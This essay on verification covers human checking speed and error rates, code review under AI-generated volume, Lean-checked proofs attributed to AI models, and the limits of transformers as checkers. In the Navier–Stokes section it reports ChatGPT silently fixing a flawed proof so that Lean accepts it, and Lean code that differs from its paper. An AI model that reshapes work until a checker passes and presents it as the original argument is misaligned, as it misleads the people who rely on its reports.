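A defender of the stricter thesis can reply that choosing a parameter afterwards will rescue almost any theory, unless someone shows that the parameter is small in the situations where people succeed. Other psychologists think the problem disappears if people use shortcuts instead of computing the best answer. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine three proposals that rely on evolution to provide suitable shortcuts or specialised abilities, and argue that they only move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review chapter, describes several cases that fit the fixed-parameter thesis but not the polynomial one, and a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty people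 experience doesn't match the computational complexity.

Even if one of these theses is right, it gives little support to the idea that people can carry out any polynomial-time check. Both theses propose a limit on every human capacity, which corresponds to the claim that every feasible problem is in P, but neither implies that people can do everything within the limit. Van Rooij's version sets a looser limit, since every problem in P is also fixed-parameter tractable. The theses are also mainly about things people do quickly and without effort, whereas checking a long certificate is slow and deliberate.

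### Small puzzles with hard instances

In 2022 Juan Pablo Franco, Peter Bossaerts, Carsten Murawski and colleagues published experiments on NP-complete problems small enough for people to solve. They asked 24 volunteers whether each of 64 formulas with five variables was satisfiable. The screen showed each clause as a light bulb with three switches. Participants set the variables by clicking, and a bulb lit up when its clause held. They had 110 seconds and 20 clicks per formula. Another 23 volunteers saw 72 maps of 20 cities and had 40 seconds per map to decide whether a route no longer than a given limit connected all the cities. The researchers compared the results with their earlier knapsack experiment, in which participants had 25 seconds to decide whether some of six items together reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

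People answered correctly 87 per cent of the time on formulas, 85 per cent on routes and 83 per cent on knapsacks. All the instances of a problem had the same number of variables, cities or items, but the researchers varied how tightly constrained they were. A random formula nearly always has a solution if it has few clauses and almost never if it has many. The hardest formulas for computers tend to lie in between, where about half have a solution. With five variables, that midpoint was at 24 clauses, and the easier groups had 10 or 35 clauses.

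The same instances were hard for people. In the middle group, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth of those in the easier groups for formulas, an eighth for routes and a quarter for knapsacks. Someone who got about 95 per cent of the easy formulas right would get about 80 per cent of the hard ones right. People also spent about 16 seconds longer on the hard formulas and 5 seconds longer on the hard routes. A second measure of difficulty was the gap between the target and the best achievable result, which for routes is the difference between the permitted length and the shortest possible length. This gap accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy among the route problems and 47 per cent among the knapsacks, but only 17 per cent among the formulas.

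The complexity class cannot explain these differences, because the easy and hard instances belong to the same NP-complete problem. The experiments also don't show how human effort grows with input size, since the researchers kept the size fixed. Matthew Dry and colleagues did vary it in 2006, and found that people drew tours through 10 to 120 points in time roughly proportional to the number of points. But those people only had to draw a good tour, not show that it was the shortest.

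In the experiment with formulas, the computer checked the participants' assignments and used light bulbs to show the result. If every bulb was lit, the assignment satisfied the formula. Participants still had to find such an assignment or rule one out. Someone who receives a certificate doesn't have to search, but someone who has to confirm a no-answer without a certificate faces much the same task as these participants.

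### Counting cars

Szymanik and Zajenkowski (2008), in *Comprehension of Simple Quantifiers*, studied a task closer to checking. They showed 40 Polish-speaking adults pictures of 15 cars in two colours, each with a sentence such as "More than half of the cars are blue". Participants had 15 seconds to decide whether each sentence was true.

| Wording | Mean time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| all, some | 2.3 seconds | 99% |
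| an even number, an odd number | 5.8 seconds | 91% |
| less than 8, more than 7 | 6.0 seconds | 92% |
| less than half, more than half | 7.3 seconds | 85% |

A program can check any of these sentences by looking at each car once, so all the checks take linear time, but they need different amounts of memory. For "all", the program stores only whether it has found an exception. For "an even number", it stores whether the count so far is even or odd. For "more than 7", it keeps a count that can stop at 8, so the count has nine possible values. For "more than half", no fixed amount of memory is enough for every picture, because the lead of one colour over the other can grow with the number of cars.

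The average times increase in the same order as the memory required, but the instances were all one size. With 15 cars, the lead has at most 31 possible values, so a program with a fixed amount of memory could check "more than half" too. Other factors could also explain the times. A person can reject "all" at the first exception, and the pictures for the numerical sentences often had counts close to the limit, such as seven cars out of 15 for "less than half". People generally take longer to compare numbers that are close together.

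A second experiment, with 30 adults and 11 cars, varied only the arrangement of the cars. When the cars were in random order, people took 6.2 seconds to check sentences with "more than half" or "less than half", and were right 79 per cent of the time. When the cars stood in two rows sorted by colour, people took 4.2 seconds and were right 89 per cent of the time, because they could pair off the cars and see which colour had some left over. Sorting the input cut the time for a linear-time check by almost a third and the error rate by about half. Whoever supplies a certificate can often arrange it to make checking easier in the same way.

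### Reading and reviewing

Marc Brysbaert analysed 190 studies in 2019 and estimated that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, someone reading eight hours a day would need almost nine days to read a certificate of a million words. The estimate is for ordinary reading, which rarely requires people to catch every mistake.

Careful checking is slower than reading. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk studied data from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own programs. They reported in 2009 that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, and that reviews at this rate found more than half of the defects. That is 18 seconds a line, enough time for an average reader to read about 70 words of prose. A 2006 study of some 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published by a company that sells review software, found that reviewers who went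 faster than 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. Neither study proves that slowing down makes reviewers more accurate, since they may also slow down when they see that the code is bad. At 200 lines an hour, a change of 10,000 lines takes 50 hours to review, and the reviewer may still miss a large share of the defects.

Organisations may not give reviewers that much time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI tools, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged). By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers,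 so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. If review time is proportional to length and the median is representative, reviewing with the same care would have taken each reviewer about three and a half times as long.

The company relied increasingly on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't directly measure how carefully they read. But the flat number of commented reviews suggests that thorough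 checking didn't increase with the amount of code.

The harm this did is less clear. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the human reviews may not have been catching much, or the defects may not have surfaced yet. As He and colleagues note, their measures miss incidents and the cost of maintaining the code, and one company enthusiastic about AI may not be typical.

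### Every pair of lines

Reading each line once isn't enough when the error lies in how two lines fit together. For example, one line may delete a file that another, 6,000 lines later, tries to open. A change of 10,000 lines has about 5 × 10^7 pairs of lines. A person comparing one pair a second would need about 1.6 years without a break to check them all, or almost eight years working eight-hour days with weekends and holidays off. A computer that compared ten million pairs a second would finish in five seconds.

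This is a mild case by the standards of complexity theory, since the number of comparisons is only about n²/2. Extra time still helps less than it would with a linear check. A person can compare every pair among about 240 lines in one eight-hour day, and among about 540 lines in five days. A linear check that covered 240 lines a day would cover 1,200 in that time.

Reviewers don't compare every pair of lines, because most pairs have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the 10,000 lines form 500 groups of 20, and only lines in the same group can affect one another. Then there are 95,000 pairs to compare, which takes about 26 hours at one second per pair. But the reviewer has to know that the groups are separate, which is a claim about nearly all of the 5 × 10^7 pairs. She may be able to rely on a programming language that prevents one part of a program from accessing another's data. Otherwise,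 she is trusting the author's description of the code, and she will miss any error that involves two groups.

### One per cent a step

The verifier in the definition of NP never makes a mistake. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent, the probability that she gets 500 steps right is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting them all right, she would need an error rate of about one in 4,700.

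An error rate of 1 per cent is plausible. In Szymanik and Zajenkowski's first experiment, people judged 85 per cent of the sentences containing "half" correctly. If every wrong answer came from an independent slip on one of the 15 cars, the error rate would be about 1.1 per cent per car. The real errors were surely more varied, so this is only a rough comparison.

How much the errors matter depends on how the steps are connected. In a long calculation, each result feeds into the next, so a single slip can make the answer wrong, but the steps of a certificate can often be judged separately. If a 500-step certificate contains one mistake, the checker has only a 1 per cent chance of overlooking it, and that chance does not depend on the certificate's length. If there is no mistake, she will wrongly object to about five steps on average, and she has a 99.3 per cent chance of objecting to at least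 one.

If she takes a second, independent look at every step she objected to, and rejects the certificate only if she still objects to at least one of them, she will accept a correct certificate about 95 per cent of the time. She will catch a single mistake about 98 per cent of the time. The second look raises the number of judgments only from 500 to roughly 505.

Repetition takes more work in a calculation where every result has to be right. If three people carry out each step and accept the majority answer, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent, and the chance of getting 500 steps right rises to 86 per cent. With five people, that chance is 99.5 per cent.

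These gains depend on the errors being independent. A person who repeats her own check may misread the same symbol twice, and different people can find the same things confusing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. On a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Even a low rate of shared errors can undo the benefit of a large group. If each step has a 0.2 per cent chance of being one that everybody gets wrong, no number of checkers can raise the probability of getting 500 steps right above 37 per cent.

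Reviewers also overlook errors. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for a medical journal. Each reviewer found fewer than three on average. If each reviewer had an independent 29 per cent chance of noticing each error, three reviewers together would find between five and six on average. They would find fewer if some errors were hard for everyone to see.

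AI reviewers seem to resemble one another more than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a person and an AI. Most of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers made were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel may therefore be useful, while a second is likely to contribute less. Human reviewers overlap so little that a second person usually finds something the first missed.

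### Judgment without a procedure

Counting the steps of a check requires a step-by-step procedure. The calculations above assume that a checker follows fixed rules, as the person with pen and paper does in Turing's model.

Much human checking doesn't fit this description. An accountant may see at once that a small bakery could not have spent four million pounds on flour. A programmer may reject a change because it will confuse customers, even though the code does what its author intended. Neither applies a written rule, and both use knowledge that is in neither the input nor the certificate. Such a judgment can take a few seconds and save days of checking. It can also be wrong for reasons that the person who made it couldn't explain.

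Researchers can still measure how reliable these judgments are, for instance by planting errors as Schroter and colleagues did, but the result holds only for errors and authors like those in the test. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes this problem in academic peer review. Reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and a long, polished manuscript as a sign of months of work. This was reasonable while good writing took effort, but AI tools now produce it on demand. Kostakos concludes that reviewers should mostly ignore the writing.

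A reviewer who relied on polish may therefore have become less accurate without changing how she works. A verifier that meets the definition of NP cannot fail this way, because it must reject every certificate for a false claim, including those no honest author would produce.

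## What is left for people when a machine checks the proof?

A proof assistant is more like the verifier in the definition of NP than any person is. In Lean, which was used for all the 2026 proofs below, a theorem is a sentence in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference in the proof follows the rules of logic. For the usual logical systems, the question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most N symbols?" belongs to NP, as long as N counts towards the size of the input. The proof is the certificate, and the kernel can check it without anyone having to follow the argument.

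Machine checking can be very fast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean and that an independent checker called nanoda accepted it in less than 28 minutes. A person reading 200 lines an hour, the pace for careful code review, would need about 43 working years to get through it.

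Strictly speaking, Lean isn't a polynomial-time verifier. A short line can make the kernel run a calculation whose running time isn't bounded by any polynomial in the line's length. When Andrew Sutherland ran another checker, lean4lean, on the proof, five of the 175,187 files exceeded its limit on computation and passed only after he raised the limit. The lack of a polynomial bound causes little trouble in practice, because whoever writes a Lean proof normally has to run the check at least once.

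### Does a proof need a reader?

Philosophers took up this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced it to well over a thousand cases and tested them by computer. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and find it convincing. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so he concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed their concept of proof to include evidence from a kind of experiment.

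Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. This seems right, and it turns the philosophical question into a practical one about what else can justify trust in a proof that no one has read.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They thought formal proofs that computer programs are correct could never earn trust this way, because the proofs were long and dull and nobody would read them. This argument assumes that people have to do the reading, and a reliable proof checker removes that need. But De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that people's requirements for a program start out informal, so the step from the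 requirements to a formal statement must be informal too, and no proof checker removes that step.

Both human referees and proof assistants have checked proofs of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages and several gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* recruited a dozen referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales meanwhile led a project to write a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. In the process, they found and repaired errors in the original text.

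Mechanical checking doesn't always take much less computation than solving. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, has only one colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The certificate for the yes-answer is a list of 7,824 colours. A person could check it against the roughly 9,500 triples in that range in 26 hours, at ten seconds per triple.

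The certificate for the no-answer takes up 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues split the problem into about a million cases and ran satisfiability solvers on them, which took about four years of processor time, or two days on 800 cores. The solvers recorded each clause they learned, and a simple program can check whether each one is a valid step. At twenty symbols a second, a person would need more than 300,000 years to read the certificate.

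Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte version that others can use to reconstruct the full record. Evelyn Lamb reported in *Nature* that reconstructing and checking it takes about 30,000 hours of processor time, or 3.4 years. That is almost as long as finding the proof, because the short version leaves out most of the solvers' work and the checker has to redo it. The check is useful because it relies on a much simpler program than the solvers.

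### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for both constructing the theory rigorously and proving that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap, but OpenAI claimed only the construction.

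A committee of five physicists assessed the claim and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint, its members checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page text. They didn't need to understand it fully, as long as Lean's kernel could check the inferences and they understood the final statement.

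The dispute is over the statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence", unless other methods establish the properties of the resulting theory. Mathematicians usually construct such a theory by approximating it on a grid of points and making the grid finer and larger. A proof of weak existence shows that some of these approximations approach a limit, but not that they all approach the same one. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, …, for instance, every second term equals 1, but the whole sequence has no limit. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only this kind of existence. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper leaves open whether the limit is unique as the volume grows.

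Woit's objection doesn't concern any step of the proof, so running Lean again cannot answer it. The committee has the expertise to judge the objection. Its members, whom Woit lists in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), include Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten.

### A proof that doesn't match its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the solution stops being smooth. The company said its system needed a further 17 hours to formalize and verify the result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

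A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found two differences. One is in a bound on the size of the first m derivatives of a function. The paper's version requires information about m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version requires m + 5, so the Lean version proves less. The other is in a bound on the effect of pressure, for which the paper and the code use different formulas and different arguments.

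Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it doesn't have to preserve a mistake in the original, or even a correct argument that is hard to formalize.

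Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code proves the theorem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on Lean for it.

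Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing a particular lemma with its formal version. Bastounis and colleagues did that twice, though they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

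People still have to understand a proof after a machine has checked it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the 166-page paper but had learned little from it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports on an open letter in which 25 leading mathematicians called solving problems a "proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people wrote the proofs, at least one person usually understood each new one. But Alpöge says he released his proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

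### Valiant's conjecture

Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture came with a notice that no human mathematician had checked it. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Determinants are easy to compute even for large matrices. The conjecture implies that no family of arithmetic circuits of polynomial size computes the permanent. Theorists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the polynomials that small circuits can compute, and VNP is a class that includes VP and the permanent.

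kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* gives the length as about 70 pages of text and 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof on the same day, 23 November 2026, about six hours later. The two take different approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Root.cz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written checkers but that no full review by mathematicians is on record. Two different proofs are better evidence than one, provided that both formal statements express the same conjecture, and a person can compare those without reading either proof.

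### What people still have to check

Someone who relies on a formal proof has to know that:

- the formal statement says what people mean by the theorem;
- the definitions it uses, and the definitions those use in turn, are the intended ones;
- the proof assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms;
- the checking program is sound, and it checked this proof of this statement.

The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If the zeta function ζ(s) is 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value at 1, where the usual zeta function has none. A reader has to know about this convention to see that the odd-looking exception for 1 is harmless.

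The definition of ζ is longer than the statement, and it depends on other definitions. One can check them by reading them all, or by seeing whether familiar facts can be proved from them. Sutherland did something similar by testing whether Alpöge's proof also yielded other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

It helped that Mathlib already contained the statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it, according to a declaration by the Lean and Mathlib communities reprinted in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). When a formal statement arrives with the proof, as for Yang–Mills, reviewers have to vet the statement afterwards.

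Mistakes in formal statements can be serious. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection, warns that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy its draft statement of Yang–Mills existence. Until September 2026, the draft also contained a contradictory axiom, so no theory could meet its definition. Any claim about every such theory would have been trivially true, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it.

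The table lists the length of four formal proofs and the number of working years, at 2,000 hours a year, needed to read each one at 200 lines an hour.

| Theorem | Text for people | Lean code | Time to read the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | about 70 pages | 73,000 lines | 9 weeks |
| Yang–Mills existence | 1,147 pages | about 1 million lines | 2.5 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines | 32 years |
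| Riemann Hypothesis | four-page note | 17 million lines | 43 years |

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and NDTV reports that Claude formalized it in 11 days in 2026. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. That line mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who knows a little Lean can check it in a minute. The Yang–Mills proof has less than a tenth as much code, but its statement requires definitions from quantum field theory that specialists disagree about. How much is left for people to check depends on the concepts in the theorem, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

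### What independent checkers add

Lean has had bugs, like other software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. But Knight and Leveson's experiment found that programs written separately from one specification can still fail on the same inputs, which is a reason not to multiply the versions' failure probabilities as if they were independent. A flaw in Lean's logic would affect every version that implements the logic correctly.

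For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the risk of a faulty checker by using two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs assume set theory, as most mathematicians do. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported list of the proof's steps, which contains only data, instead of the original Lean files. Those files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and a malicious one might interfere with the check.

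To check that the proof was of the right theorem, the communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. This guards against a common fault mentioned by users on Lean Zulip, the community's discussion forum, in which people change the theorem or add axioms and then announce a proof. But acceptance by any number of checkers is not evidence that the statement captures what people meant.

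### Claims that nobody has formalized

A proof assistant can check a claim only after someone has stated it formally. In the article on the Yang–Mills result, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town notes that physicists have no agreed statement of what a theory of quantum gravity would have to prove. Even when there is a formal theorem, people can claim more in ordinary language than it proves. OpenAI described one of its results as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why some particles have mass. Lean can verify that a mathematical object exists, but not that this description of it is accurate.

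Software is an intermediate case, because people can state many requirements formally but the statements are long. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a formal proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has about 8,700 lines, the proof about 200,000 and the specification about 4,900. The specification takes far less time to read than the proof, but it is more than half as long as the program, and a customer who reads all of it may still have forgotten to ask for something. Programmers also reject changes that will confuse customers, and no one knows how to write a formal specification that would rule those changes out.

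## What can a weaker language model check?

When nobody can state a claim formally, or there are too many claims for people to read, a language model can act as the judge. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The judging model is often weaker than the system it checks, because weaker models are cheaper to run and sometimes easier to trust. Theorists have proved what the best possible model of a given design could compute, and experimenters have measured how often particular models judge correctly.

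### Answering at once

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions work in parallel. Each takes a weighted average of information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then processes the result separately. A longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

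Circuits of a similar shape define the class TC⁰. They use "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, which can take any number of bits. A majority gate outputs "true" when more than half of its inputs are true. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output, must stay below a fixed limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can decide only problems in TC⁰. They assume that, for an input of n tokens, the model uses O(log n)-bit numbers and the separate processing at each position needs little memory. For a million tokens, 20 bits are enough to point to any position but far too few to store the whole text. Such proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026)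 explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Averaging n numbers requires majority gates but only constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant.

TC⁰ is contained in P, but nobody knows whether the two are equal. If they differ, TC⁰ contains none of the P-complete problems, which are the problems in P to which all others in P can be translated using very little memory. One such problem is determining what a given Boolean circuit outputs on a given input. So unless TC⁰ = P, no transformer that answers at once can check, for circuits of every size, whether a proposed input makes the circuit output "true". An ordinary program can do this by evaluating each gate once.

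Many familiar certificates can be checked despite this limit. To check a three-colouring, a circuit can compare the two ends of every edge at once and combine the results with one "and" gate. Cook's translation gives every problem in NP a certificate of this kind, the record of a verifier's run, because a circuit of constant depth can test all the constraints on that record at once. However, the record for a run of 10^9 steps took almost four gigabytes, far more than fits in 256,000 tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of the longest input that a real transformer accepts.

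### Writing out the steps

A model can also write the intermediate steps itself, which is called a chain of thought. It adds each token to the text and rereads the whole text before producing the next one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers that write polynomially many intermediate tokens can decide exactly the problems in P.

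The proof simulates a Turing machine one step per token. Each token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way its head moved. The model has no tape, so it has to work out from these records which symbol is now under the head. Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes "a" and moves right, writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote "b", so "b" is the current symbol. Attention can add up the moves and find the earlier record.

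If CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can decide with t(n) intermediate tokens, and TIME(t(n)) the class that Turing machines can decide in O(t(n)) steps, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

ignoring logarithmic factors in the last term. The table combines these bounds with others from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can decide |
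|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | everything a program with a fixed amount of memory can decide in one pass, and nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| polynomial in n | exactly P |

The simulation requires an idealised transformer. Its attention divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models give every position some weight. Each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself, and the model rescales its numbers between layers slightly more flexibly than usual. Its precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's total length. The upper bounds require only the limit on precision.

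As Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical. Simulating a check of a billion steps would take a billion tokens, about 4,000 times as many as fit in a 256,000-token input. Generating them at 100 tokens a second would take almost four months.

### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. The limits are also asymptotic, so a transformer may still solve small instances of a problem outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge for the field is to relate such theorems to the behaviour of trained models.

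Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) address part of this challenge in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. A plan is a list of actions, each with preconditions that must hold first and effects that change the state of the world. An ordinary program checks a plan by going through the actions in order, testing each one's preconditions and updating the state, then testing whether the final state meets the goal. Sarrof and colleagues asked when a transformer that has seen only short plans can learn to check long ones.

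Sarrof and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether counting is enough to check a plan. For example, a plan might add red balls to a bag of coloured balls or remove all the red ones. If the rules allow adding red only when the bag has none, and removing it only when the bag has some, then additions and removals alternate. A checker can then tell whether the bag contains red by comparing the number of additions with the number of removals. The researchers proved that, under a formal model of training, transformers learn to check such plans at any length. The same holds for plans whose actions never make anything false.

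Counting additions and removals fails if the rules allow adding red when it is already there. After "add, add, remove", additions outnumber removals, but the bag contains no red. The checker has to find the last action that affected red instead. The theory predicts that transformers trained on short plans will fail on longer ones in some planning problems of this kind, and in certain problems where an action's effect depends on the current state. For example, if pressing a switch toggles a lamp between on and off, the checker has to know whether the number of presses was even or odd. Experiments on several planning problems agreed with these predictions.

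A program that reads the plan once can keep track of the red balls or the lamp with a single bit. Counting needs more memory as the plan gets longer, but it is the task transformers learn to do at any length. People who judged pictures of cars were faster with "an even number" than with "more than half", as the memory requirements would suggest. The order seems to be reversed for transformers, because attention makes it easy to average over many positions at once.

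The predicted failure with the red balls is a failure to learn, from short examples, a rule that also works on long ones. Lack of expressive power doesn't explain it, since, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, one idealised type of transformer can recognise every pattern in a class that includes "the last relevant action was an addition". A chain of thought could help, because a model that wrote down the contents of the bag after each action would need only the latest contents and the next action at each step.

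### GPT-4 as a checker

Early measurements showed that a capable model could be very unreliable at simple checks. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on tasks whose solutions short programs can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the actions and conditions renamed. For example, an action called "succumb" requires a condition called "pain".

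| Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |

GPT-4 judged 72.4 per cent of the colourings correctly. A program that rejected every colouring would have scored 76.4 per cent. GPT-4's criticisms often mentioned edges that weren't in the graph, although the graphs were small. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

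The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Blocksworld. A program checks both with the same operations, so the renaming can't affect the complexity of the task. Yet GPT-4 rejected about one valid plan in six in the original version and nearly all of them in the renamed one. This suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words, unless the renamed plans were much harder to follow for some other reason.

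Using a language model as the checker can do more harm than good. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers over several rounds, the share of graphs it coloured correctly fell from 16 to 2 per cent, because it kept discarding correct colourings. But in ordinary Blocksworld, self-criticism raised its success rate from 40 to 55 per cent. With an exact program as the checker, GPT-4 coloured 38 per cent of the graphs correctly when the program reported only "right" or "wrong", and 37 per cent when it also identified the first bad edge. Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer, gave 40 per cent. The exact verdicts were evidently more useful than the explanations of errors.

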